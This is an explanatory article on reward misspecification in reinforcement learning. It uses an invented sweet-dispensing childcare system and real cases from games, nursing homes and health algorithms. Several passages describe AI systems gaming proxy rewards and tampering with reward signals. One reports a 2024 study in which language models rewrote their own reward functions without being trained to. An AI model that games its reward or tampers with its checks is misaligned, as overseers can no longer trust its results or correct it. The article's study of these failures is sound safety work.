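# Reward misspecification: when a learned system optimises a proxy for what a user wants

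## What is reward misspecification, and how does the child given sweets illustrate it?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the number a learning system is trained to increase and what people want from it. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Programmers choose the rule that produces the number, but they can rarely write down everything they care about, so they pick something they can measure. Where the measurement and the goal disagree, the system learns to increase the measurement. Researchers have documented this in game-playing programs, simulated robots and chatbots. Organisations that manage people by targets have a similar problem, and some of the vocabulary comes from economics and management.

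### A child, a microphone and a sweet dispenser

In an invented example, a parent installs a system to help with a small child who often cries in the late afternoon from hunger, tiredness or boredom. The system earns one point for every minute in which its microphone picks up no crying. This rule is its *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and training pushes the system to raise that number. When the child cries, the system can start dinner, read a story aloud, call the parent from the next room, or release a sweet from a dispenser. Its *policy* is its learned way of choosing among these responses, here a list of four probabilities that each start at one quarter.

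Suppose the four responses turn out like this over the half hour after the crying begins (the figures are made up):

| Response | Minutes until crying stops | Points in the half hour | Dinner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweet | 1 | 29 | Child leaves most of it |
| Story | 6 | 24 | Child eats late |
| Call the parent | 8 | 22 | Parent cooks, child eats |
| Start dinner | 20 | 10 | Child eats |

In the first week the system tries every response. After each half hour it compares the points it earned with its average, about 21, and makes the response it just used more likely if the points were above average and less likely if they were below. Sweets gain the most probability, and dinner loses the most because the child keeps crying while the food cooks. Stories gain a little at first, but the average rises as the system gives more sweets. Once it gives sweets seven times in ten and each other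 response one time in ten, the average is near 26, so a story, which earns 24 points, is now below average and stories become less likely too. After some weeks the system gives a sweet for nearly every cry. Then it happens to release a sweet a few minutes before the child usually cries, earns 30 points out of 30, and gradually shifts towards giving sweets on a schedule.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes failures of this kind to how the task is specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The points are a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the parent's *true objective*. That objective is a child who eats properly, rests and is reasonably content, whether or not anyone can write that down or measure it. The proxy ranks sweets highest and dinner lowest, nearly the reverse of the parent's ranking.

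Some of the harm would eventually lower the points, since a child with toothache cries. But this system scores each response only on the half hour that follows it, so a toothache in March doesn't lower the score for giving sweets in January.

Designers often reward a proxy because the true objective gives the learner too little feedback. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, describes the dungeon game NetHack, where players so rarely reach the real goal that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The parent has the same difficulty because the child won't be a healthy adult for many years, but the system needs a reward signal now.

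### Between the microphone and the child's good

The points can part from the child's good in three places, and closing one gap leaves the others open.

A microphone registers only sound, and a silent child is not necessarily calm. The child may be asleep, absorbed in a puzzle, frightened, or out in the garden beyond the microphone's range, and each of these earns the same points. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so can earn the full reward by closing its eyes. They add that there is in theory a reward function, based only on the robot's actions and observations, that always matches the true objective, but that it is often too complicated to use. Better instruments, such as an added camera, do narrow the gap between what the parent measures and what the parent wants.

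A system that measured calm perfectly would still give the child sweets, because sweets do calm the child. The parent wanted calm largely as a sign of something else. Before the system arrived, a calm child had usually eaten and slept, and calm was a fair indicator of this because nobody was producing it by other means. Similarly, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses tracks how much it cleans, until its reward depends on bleach and it can earn more reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Part of the problem is also that calm leaves out other things the parent cares about, such as teeth, table manners and the child learning to wait. As Amodei and colleagues point out, an objective based on one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant.

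Even if the reward matches the parent's wishes exactly, the child may go without dinner, because an exhausted parent may want a quiet evening and approve of the sweets. Whether this reward is misspecified depends on whose objective counts as the true one, and people disagree about what is good for children. Measuring the parent's wishes more precisely will not help, because the missing facts are about the child.

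### Hacking, tampering and learning the wrong goal

The household's rule was misspecified as soon as the parent set it, before the first sweet. *Reward hacking*, which is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true objective, came later. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) draws the same distinction in the story of King Midas. The king's inaccurate wish is the misspecification, and the hacking begins when the genie optimises it. Without the sweet dispenser, the household's reward function would be just as wrong, but the worst the system could do is read too many stories.

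*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats a more formal definition from work published in 2022, in which a proxy is *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. "Always give a sweet" and "always start dinner" are such a pair, with 29 points and 10 points respectively. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, not that training will ever lead a system to the worse policy.

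If the system had a mechanical arm, it could put a cushion over the microphone and score 30 points out of 30 whatever the child did. If it discovered this by trial and error, the cushion would earn it more points than the sweets. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this *reward tampering*, meaning that the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They distinguish corrupting the information that goes into the reward function, as the cushion does, from altering the function itself, as the system would if it edited its own program to count each minute as a thousand. Handing out sweets is neither, since the microphone works and the room really is quiet.

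Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. That has changed somewhat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did this less than one percent of the time in the test environments, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review cautions that such an artificial training sequence may never arise naturally.

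A system can also go wrong when the reward is right. Suppose the parent somehow fixes the rule, so that the system earns points only when the child gets what they need at that moment. If every cry during training comes from hunger, a system that has learned "answer crying with food" earns full marks. When the child later cries from an earache, the system still serves food. This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced it with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside a bot that always took the correct route. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong route, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and repeatedly received negative rewards, which it could observe. An agent whose view the researchers had turned upside down got stuck, which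 they count as ordinary incompetence rather than goal misgeneralisation.

One way to tell the cases apart is by how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. Sweets before dinner score 29 out of 30, while pasta for an earache scores nothing, or would if training were still running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both faults.

Researchers define "tampering", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" differently, which matters when comparing their results. Amodei and colleagues count tampering as a form of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude simply gaming a reward function, but concede that corrupting the function's input is one kind of gaming. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, whereas *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*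 (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what happens in training and studies the specification gaming that occurs when trained models are used.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known real case is an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, described in OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, and get none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

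The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues class the CoastRunners targets as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward meant to lead a learner towards a distant goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that one kind of shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Every situation *s* has a value φ(*s*), and the learner receives γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount on later rewards.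 With no discount, these rewards add up to zero for a boat that circles back to its starting point, whereas the CoastRunners targets rewarded the boat again on every lap.

The layout of the course also mattered. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. The lagoon gave the boat a way to earn reward without doing what was wanted, as the sweet dispenser does for the household system. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the scoring rule alone. I expect the same is true of the parent's rule, which looks sensible until one lists what the system can do. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations or ratings instead of a hand-written reward, but that approach goes wrong in other ways.

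### From King Midas to machine learning

The worry is much older than the boat example. In the Greek myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied such tales to learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener was as concerned about speed as about error. When a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they need to be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

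In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, as when universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. That seems fair for organisations, where professional standards and colleagues can pull employees back towards B, but the household system has only its points to guide it.

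Britain adopted a new approach to monetary policy in 1971, which the economist Charles Goodhart called troublesome to operate in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Statistical relationships that had looked dependable broke down, and the worst breakdowns were in the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart told a 1975 conference in Sydney that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to the recollection reprinted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), the remark was a humorous throwaway line.

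In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning, using a cleaning robot as their running example. They argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals the system can only partly observe and correlations that fail under strong optimisation, and that researchers could study those causes by experiment rather than blame each bad objective on an incompetent designer and fix it case by case.

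## What does evidence from caregiving show about treating calm as success?

The household system is invented, but parents, nurses and care homes face much the same choice every day. The people they look after often can't explain what is wrong, so caregivers can hear at once whether the distress has stopped but may not learn for years whether they did the right thing. Studies of real care can test parts of the example, starting with the claim that something sweet stops a child's crying.

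### Sugar and the signs of pain

Sugar quietens newborns, so hospitals may put a few drops of sucrose solution on a baby's tongue before pricking the heel for a blood test. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that sucrose lowered babies' scores on a standard pain scale by 1.74 points at 30 seconds after the prick and by 2.14 points at 60 seconds. The scale combines facial expression with heart rate and blood oxygen and runs to 21, so these effects are modest. They were clearest in preterm babies. In babies born at term, the drop at 30 seconds was only 0.87 points, which could be due to chance. For blood drawn from a vein, *Effectiveness of sucrose for venipuncture analgesia in neonates*, by Bueno, Candido and colleagues, covers 29 studies with 2,764 infants. Across the seven studies that compared sucrose with a control during the procedure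 and 30 seconds after it, sucrose lowered pain scores by about 0.8 standard deviations.

In *Oral sucrose and a pacifier for pain relief during simple procedures*, a randomised trial with preterm infants, the sucrose dose was half a millilitre of solution containing only 0.12 grams of sugar, about a thirtieth of a teaspoon. Babies given both sucrose and a pacifier cried for 4.6 seconds on average. Sterile water, a pacifier, and the two together did not differ in their effect on pain, which suggests that the sweetness accounted for most of the effect.

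It is less clear whether the sugar removes the pain or only its outward signs. Slater and colleagues (2010), in *Oral sucrose as an analgesic drug for procedural pain in newborn infants*, recorded newborns' brain activity during a heel prick. Babies given sucrose scored lower on the pain scale than babies given water, but their brains' response to the prick did not differ significantly. The trial was small, and electrical activity at the scalp is an indirect measure of pain, so the babies given sucrose may still have suffered less, but a nurse couldn't have determined this from their crying alone.

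Giving the sucrose is still reasonable, because the nurse knows why the baby is crying, the pain is brief, and nobody takes the quiet as a sign that the baby has eaten or slept. The household system, however, gives its sweet every afternoon without identifying the cause of the cry.

### Parents learn from quiet too

Researchers use the term *food to soothe* for feeding a child to stop distress that hunger did not cause. In *The combined effect of family environment and parents' characteristics*, Lozano‐Casanova, Sospedra and colleagues (2024) surveyed 846 parents of one-year-olds in Spain. About a quarter said that they at least sometimes offered food to calm a crying or fussy child. The question did not rule out hunger, so some of this was probably ordinary feeding. Tired parents were more likely to do it. Each extra point on a fatigue scale from 10 to 50 was associated with about 5 percent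 higher odds, so a parent who scored ten points higher would have roughly 1.7 times the odds. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show that tiredness causes the feeding. Parents who felt more competent were also more likely to offer food, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to struggling parents.

McFarren, Vazquez and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding feeding practices of Latinx mothers of infants and toddlers*, interviewed 14 mothers in Texas whose children, aged 6 to 18 months, were heavy for their length. The mothers often fed a child because it was crying or they expected it to cry. One mother, whose husband urged her not to give more, admitted that "sometimes my heart wins". Another gave her son a bottle at night so that he would go back to sleep. Several knew that their child drank too much milk, but feared that nothing else would stop the crying.

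These mothers were giving breast milk, formula or cow's milk. Much of the research on using food to soothe also concerns milk or food in general, and seldom sweets. It is better evidence about feeding as a response to crying of any kind than about sugar.

Steinsbekk, Barker and colleagues (2017) write in *Emotional Feeding and Emotional Eating* that parents probably keep feeding upset children because it works, and that it can relieve the parent's distress as well as the child's. So the parent learns from the child's quiet much as the household system does. But the parent also sees the uneaten dinner and hears what the doctor says about the child's weight, which can discourage the feeding.

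### Teaching mothers to try something else first

The best evidence on changing this habit comes from INSIGHT, a randomised trial in central Pennsylvania. Between 2012 and 2014, the researchers recruited first-time mothers from one maternity ward and assigned 140 to lessons in "responsive parenting" and 139 to lessons of similar intensity on home safety. Nurses visited each home four times in the first year. *INSIGHT responsive parenting intervention and infant feeding practices* (Savage, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the responsive parenting lessons covered how to recognise hunger and fullness, and how to answer other kinds of crying by swaddling, rocking or offering a pacifier.

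Adams, Marini and colleagues (2019) explain in *Ecological momentary assessment of using food to soothe during infancy* that the nurses told mothers to calm the baby first, then feed it if it showed signs of hunger. Nobody was to withhold a feed the baby needed. Calming the baby was therefore a step towards finding out what it wanted, whereas the household system registers success once the crying stops.

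The trained mothers reported using food to soothe their babies less often than the control group did. When their babies were 28 weeks old, about 20 percent said they fed immediately at least half of the times the baby cried, compared with 37 percent of the control group. Mothers also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often they fed to keep the baby quiet in particular places, such as the car or a doctor's waiting room. At 44 weeks the trained mothers averaged 2.16 and the control group 2.56, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. The gap was almost as large, at 0.51, for feeding in response to the baby's distress or the mother's own stress.

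The mothers reported their own behaviour and knew what the nurses hoped to hear. Savage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the groups differed much less in what they said they fed their babies than in when and why they fed them, although everyone knows the approved answers about food too. At age one, the trained mothers reported giving vegetables a little more often and salty snacks less often, but the groups' reports did not differ for sweets, juice or sugary drinks.

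Adams and colleagues relied less on memory by giving 157 of the mothers a phone that beeped five times a day for about a week, when the babies were three and eight weeks old. At each beep, the mother recorded how often the baby had fussed in the past few hours and what she had tried first. At three weeks, the control mothers had 1.9 times the other group's odds of feeding first. At eight weeks they had 1.4 times the odds, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups were more likely to feed first at night.

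The babies in the two groups fussed about equally often, so counting fusses would have shown no difference between the mothers. The household's microphone, which records minutes of fussing rather than episodes, might have shown a difference, though not necessarily in the trained mothers' favour.

Trained mothers also said that feeding soothed best in 49.5 percent of fusses, against 61 percent for the control group. Savage and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that mothers who had learned other methods depended less on food. If they are right, feeding ranks as the best way to quieten a baby partly because parents have practised little else.

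A later trial called Sleep SAAF adapted the lessons for African American families in Georgia, because the INSIGHT mothers were mostly white and college-educated. Hernandez, Lavner and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep SAAF responsive parenting intervention improves mothers’ feeding practices*, analysed 190 mothers and babies at 16 weeks. Trained mothers put less pressure on babies to finish a feed, and 17 percent of them soothed with drinks other than milk, compared with 33 percent of the control group. The groups did not differ on the main scales measuring the use of food to soothe. This only weakly contradicts INSIGHT, because the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 standard deviations or more, and INSIGHT's effects at the same age were 0.33 and 0.40. But the trained mothers scored slightly higher on feeding in response to emotion, so the trial does not support that part of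 the INSIGHT result.

The parents of these children presumably care about health, and the results for health are weaker. *Identifying behavior change techniques (BCTs) in responsive feeding interventions*, a systematic review, reports that at age one the INSIGHT children whose mothers had the training were on average at the 57th percentile of weight for length, compared with the 64th in the control group. Paul, Savage and colleagues followed the children to age three in *Effect of a responsive parenting educational intervention on childhood weight outcomes*. Body mass index (BMI) was 0.28 standard deviations lower in the trained group. Overweight was also less common in that group, at 11.2 percent compared with 19.8 percent, but chance could explain both this difference and the difference in BMI percentile, which the researchers had earlier named as their primary outcome.

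By age nine, little of the early difference in weight between the two groups remained. *Long term effects of a responsive parenting intervention*, published in 2025, gives an average BMI from ages three to nine of 16.64 in the intervention group and 17.07 in the control group, with the difference found only among girls. Rates of overweight and obesity were similar in both groups at ages five, six and nine. The nurses had also advised parents on sleep, play and handling emotions, so the early difference can't be attributed solely to changes in the use of food to soothe.

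### What children learn about food and feelings

Adults who regularly feed children when they are upset may teach them to eat when upset. Steinsbekk and colleagues tested this with 801 children in Trondheim, Norway. When the children were six, eight and ten, parents reported how often they gave food to make an upset child feel better (*emotional feeding*) and how often the child ate more when worried, annoyed or anxious (*emotional eating*). More emotional feeding at six was associated with more emotional eating at eight, even after the researchers adjusted for the child's earlier eating and BMI. The same was true between eight and ten.

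The child's eating predicted the parent's later feeding equally strongly. Both links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in one behaviour predicted a difference of 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations in the other behaviour two years later, compared with around 0.4 to 0.55 in the same behaviour. Because parents reported both behaviours, the way they answer questionnaires could account for some of the connection. Most also reported very little emotional feeding, with averages near 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

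A child's temperament may also affect how often parents use food as comfort. Children who were moody and quick to anger at four had parents who did more emotional feeding at six, and they ate more for emotional reasons themselves. *Biological and Psychosocial Processes in the Development of Children's Appetitive Traits*, a review, describes research in which mothers of babies aged two to seven months were more likely to calm them with food if the babies had a difficult temperament. Comparisons between children who get a lot of comfort food and children who get little are therefore partly comparisons between difficult and easy children. In the invented household, too, a child who cries more gets more sweets.

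*Parental feeding and child eating* (2016) looked at a slightly different practice, using food as a reward, in 797 Norwegian children. More use of food as a reward at age six predicted more emotional overeating two years later. There was no sign here that the children's eating changed what the parents did, which slightly strengthens the case that parents' feeding practices affect children's eating.

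Laboratory studies don't rely on parents to report what children eat, but they are small. In *Inducing preschool children's emotional eating*, Blissett, Haycraft and Farrow (2010) gave 25 children aged three to five a meal until they were full, put some of them in a bad mood, and then offered snacks. Among children whose mothers often used food to manage emotions, those in a bad mood ate more chocolate than those who weren't. Among the other children, those in a bad mood ate less, which fits the idea that upset children naturally lose their appetite and have to learn to eat for comfort.

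A follow-up two years later, reported in *Teaching our children when to eat* (Farrow, Haycraft and Blissett, 2015), had a less clear result. The team promised each child a toy for finishing a colouring task. For half of the children the last crayon was missing, and the researcher said that they could not have the toy. While the researcher looked for the crayon, the children could eat crisps, biscuits, chocolate, breadsticks, carrots and grapes. The crayon turned up after four minutes and every child got the toy. The upset children ate 109 kilocalories on average and the others 30, although all had just had lunch.

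Mothers' use of food as a reward predicted which children would overeat two years later, as did restricting food for health reasons. How often mothers used food to manage emotions did not. None of these findings is secure, including the lack of a link with emotional feeding, because the analysis covered only 35 children, with just five in the group that was both upset and accustomed to getting food as a reward.

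Boredom has a similar effect on snacking. In an experiment led by Rebecca Stone at Aston University, young children who were already full ate 95 kilocalories when bored and 59 when in a neutral mood (Medical Xpress, 2023). A bored child will therefore often accept a snack, and a parent may reasonably take this for hunger.

The evidence that feeding or eating for comfort makes children heavier is mixed. Steinsbekk and colleagues found no relation between emotional feeding and BMI. *Exploring the Impact of Emotional Eating in Children* (Mentzelou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of adolescents in which only one of six longitudinal studies linked emotional eating to later weight. Feeding for comfort and eating for comfort probably reinforce each other a little, but it is much less certain that a child fed this way will become overweight.

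### Sugar rationing and screens

Better evidence against sugar itself comes from the end of rationing in Britain. The government rationed sugar during the Second World War and stopped in September 1953, and average consumption roughly doubled soon afterwards. Children conceived only slightly apart therefore began life on quite different diets, for reasons unrelated to how much they cried or how their parents raised them. *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life protected against chronic disease* (Gracner, Boone and Gertler, 2024) compared about 60,000 such people using UK Biobank, a large health database.

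People who had spent their early life under rationing had about 35 percent less risk of type 2 diabetes in adulthood and about 20 percent less risk of high blood pressure. Those who did develop diabetes developed it about four years later, and those who developed high blood pressure did so about two years later. Rationing during pregnancy accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk, so part of the effect came from the mother's diet.

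The study has weaknesses. Butter, cheese and meat came off the ration in 1954, within the same period, and UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than average. The sugar was also not given to soothe anyone. But the diseases appeared decades after the diet that contributed to them, too late for parents to learn from them.

Many parents now use a phone or tablet instead of food to calm their children. Radesky, Kaciroti and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Associations Between Use of Mobile Devices for Calming and Emotional Reactivity and Executive Functioning in Children Aged 3 to 5 Years*, followed 422 children for six months. Among boys, more frequent use of devices for calming was associated with stronger emotional reactions three months later (a correlation of about 0.2). They found a weaker link among especially active, impulsive children. Konok and colleagues (2024), in *Cure for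 tantrums?*, asked 265 parents similar questions twice, a year apart, and found that children whose parents had often calmed them with devices were later worse at managing anger.

Both studies relied on parents' reports, and neither assigned devices at random. A boy who is becoming harder to handle will probably get the tablet more often, just as a difficult baby gets more milk. The researchers suggest that a child distracted by a screen misses a chance to practise calming down. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it the way INSIGHT tested using food to soothe, by teaching some parents an alternative and following the children.

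### Quiet in the nursing home

Like small children, some people with dementia can't explain their distress. They sometimes shout, hit out or wander because they are in pain, frightened or bored. Finding the cause takes staff and time, but antipsychotic drugs can make a resident quiet without that effort. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that older patients with dementia in clinical trials were about 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to die on these drugs as on a placebo.

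The US government began publishing the share of each nursing home's long-term residents who receive antipsychotics, and later made it part of the home's star rating. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, because the drugs may be the right treatment for them. This exception is sensible, but it also gave homes a way to improve their rating without taking anyone off the drugs, since a resident newly diagnosed with schizophrenia drops out of the count.

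*Phony Diagnoses Hide High Rates of Drugging at Nursing Homes*, a *New York Times* investigation (Thomas, Gebeloff and Silver-Greenberg, 2021), reported that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70 percent since 2012. One resident in nine had the diagnosis, compared with about one person in 150 in the general population. Official figures put fewer than 15 percent of residents on antipsychotics, but the reporters found that the true share was at least 21 percent when they counted all residents.

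Some of those diagnoses must be genuine, because many people with schizophrenia need residential care in old age. But the illness usually appears before the age of 40, which makes a first diagnosis at 80 suspicious. Government inspectors also found that nearly a third of the long-term residents whom homes had recorded as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claim for treating it. In 2023 the agency that runs Medicare began auditing the diagnoses and lowering the ratings of homes that could not support them.

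Staff took a resident's quietness as a sign of good care, even when drugs had produced it. The government introduced a measure to discourage this, but some homes entered false diagnoses in the records used to calculate it. In the household example, the drug corresponds to the sweet and the false diagnosis to the cushion over the microphone. The measure did have some benefit, because some homes cut their use of the drugs. But the published rate improved more than the residents' treatment did, and families who chose a home by its rating could not see the difference.

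### When cost stands in for illness

A proxy can fail even when nobody tries to exploit it. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. Places are limited, so many use software to predict who needs them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

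The program predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Cost is a natural choice because sick people generally cost more and insurers already record it. But it also depends on whether people get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care and lower trust between Black patients and their doctors as reasons. The program did not use race in its predictions, but it learned to predict lower costs for patients who had received less care, so it ranked them as needing less help.

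The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would have been 46.5 percent if equally ill patients had been given the same chance of selection.

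An ordinary test of accuracy would not have revealed this, because the program predicted costs well for both groups. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The error was in choosing cost as the target, and the researchers found it only because they could compare the scores with a separate measure of health.

The researchers then changed what the program predicted and kept everything else the same. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the program was trained to predict cost, and 26.7 percent when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With that version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given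 score fell by 84 percent.

The new target, a count of illnesses, is still a proxy. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who seldom see a doctor have both fewer recorded diagnoses and lower costs. The original gap may therefore have been wider than the study measured. But the count is much closer than cost to what the programme was meant to find, and the switch needed no better algorithm and mostly used data that hospitals already had.

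### Answering the cry

Carers still have reason to care about calm, because a crying child is usually unhappy and ending that unhappiness is worth something in itself, whatever happens at dinner. The INSIGHT nurses taught mothers to respond to crying promptly, and in a way that fitted the cause and the child's age. At night, though, mothers were to give a baby a chance to settle by itself, then try patting it, and only then pick it up.

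Training mothers in responsive parenting seems to have benefited their children beyond any effect on weight. *Effect of the INSIGHT Responsive Parenting Intervention on Parenting and Child Behavior* (2023) reports that the children of trained mothers behaved better at ages three and six, and that these mothers kept more consistent rules and routines when the children were six. But the trained mothers were no more sensitive to their children than mothers in the control group, so the improvement may have come more from the routines than from the soothing.

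The trained mothers wanted quiet as much as anyone with a newborn, but they had learned to keep asking whether a calm baby was also hungry. The problem with the household system is that it scores only quiet. If the parent in the example removed quiet from the score, the system would have no reason to go to a child who is crying alone in a bedroom.

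## When does pursuing a stand-in start to do harm?

A system that pursues calm can do good for a while before it does harm. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose the household has 10 units of effort each day. It spends *c* units on calming the child and *n* units on feeding it properly. The true objective is √*c* + √*n*, so each extra unit of either helps less than the one before. The proxy is *c* alone. At the start, *c* is 1 and *n* is 5, which leaves 4 units unused.

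| Stage | Calm (the proxy) | Nutrition | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 5 | 3.24 |
| Idle effort goes to calm | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Nutrition starts to lose effort | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Most effort goes to calm | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| All effort goes to calm | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

While some effort is unused, adding calm takes nothing away from the child's nutrition, and the true value rises to 4.47, the most that ten units can produce. After that, every unit added to calm has to be taken from nutrition. The first few moves do little harm because the gain in calm nearly offsets the loss in nutrition, but each move does more harm than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.16 to the value of calm and reduces the value of nutrition from 1 to 0.

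The proxy rises throughout, from 1 to 10, so a parent who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement. The harm also comes late, because the true value drops below its starting level only when nutrition has less than 0.006 units left.

### How much damage an incomplete proxy can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this pattern in a general setting where a person cares about several attributes of the world and a robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy covers, and score higher.

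Their main theorem states that if a missing attribute can fall far enough, a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit will leave the person below any given level of wellbeing, however low. Under the theorem's conditions, this holds for every incomplete proxy and every route the robot might take.

In the effort example, the fall in true value is limited because √*c* + √*n* can't go below zero. The fall can be unlimited if the true objective is instead −*e*^(−*c*) − *e*^(−*n*), which also has diminishing returns but puts no limit on how bad a shortage can be. With this objective, the starting point is worth −0.37. If nutrition can't go below 0, the system ends at −1. If nutrition can go down to −5, where negative numbers mean the child is losing weight, the system ends at 15 units of calm and a value of −148. With a floor of −10, the value is about −22,000.

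The theorem needs all of the following assumptions, and the harm can shrink or disappear when one of them fails.

| Assumption | If it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The proxy leaves out something that matters. | A proxy that covered everything, with the right weights, would rise only when the child was better off. |
| The attributes compete for limited resources. | If calm had its own budget, the system could maximise it without touching dinner. |
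| More of every attribute is better. | Losing a missing attribute may do no harm. If the proxy left out sugar, driving sugar to zero might help. |
| Going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad, as it does when returns diminish. | If a unit of calm were always worth two units of nutrition, the household should spend everything on calm. |
| A missing attribute can fall very low. | The damage has a limit, and the child may even end up better off than at the start. |
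| The system pushes the proxy all the way. | A system that stopped at 5 units of calm would leave the child at the best point. |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, which compete for users' limited attention. Optimising a proxy that covered any two of these four attributes eventually left the designers worse off than before. They also show that the harm disappears if the robot can hold the attributes the proxy omits constant, or if people keep updating the proxy in the right way, though both are hard in practice.

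In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment, in which workers divide their effort between several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. Larger bonuses for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. The best contract may therefore be a flat wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work very well. A flat wage would not work for the household system, though, because it acts only to earn points.

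### An objection to the theorem, and to proxies

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that proxies tend to fail but thinks the theorem gives the wrong explanation. Neth objects to the fourth assumption in the table, which mathematicians call compactness.

Compactness alone doesn't imply harm, because the result also depends on how far the missing attributes can fall. In the effort example, if the household had started with 4 units of nutrition instead of 5, the starting value would have been 3.00, and putting all the effort into calm would have raised it to 3.16. Compactness also excludes some cases where proxies do harm. It rules out any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, but the original effort example has such a limit and still ends below its starting value.

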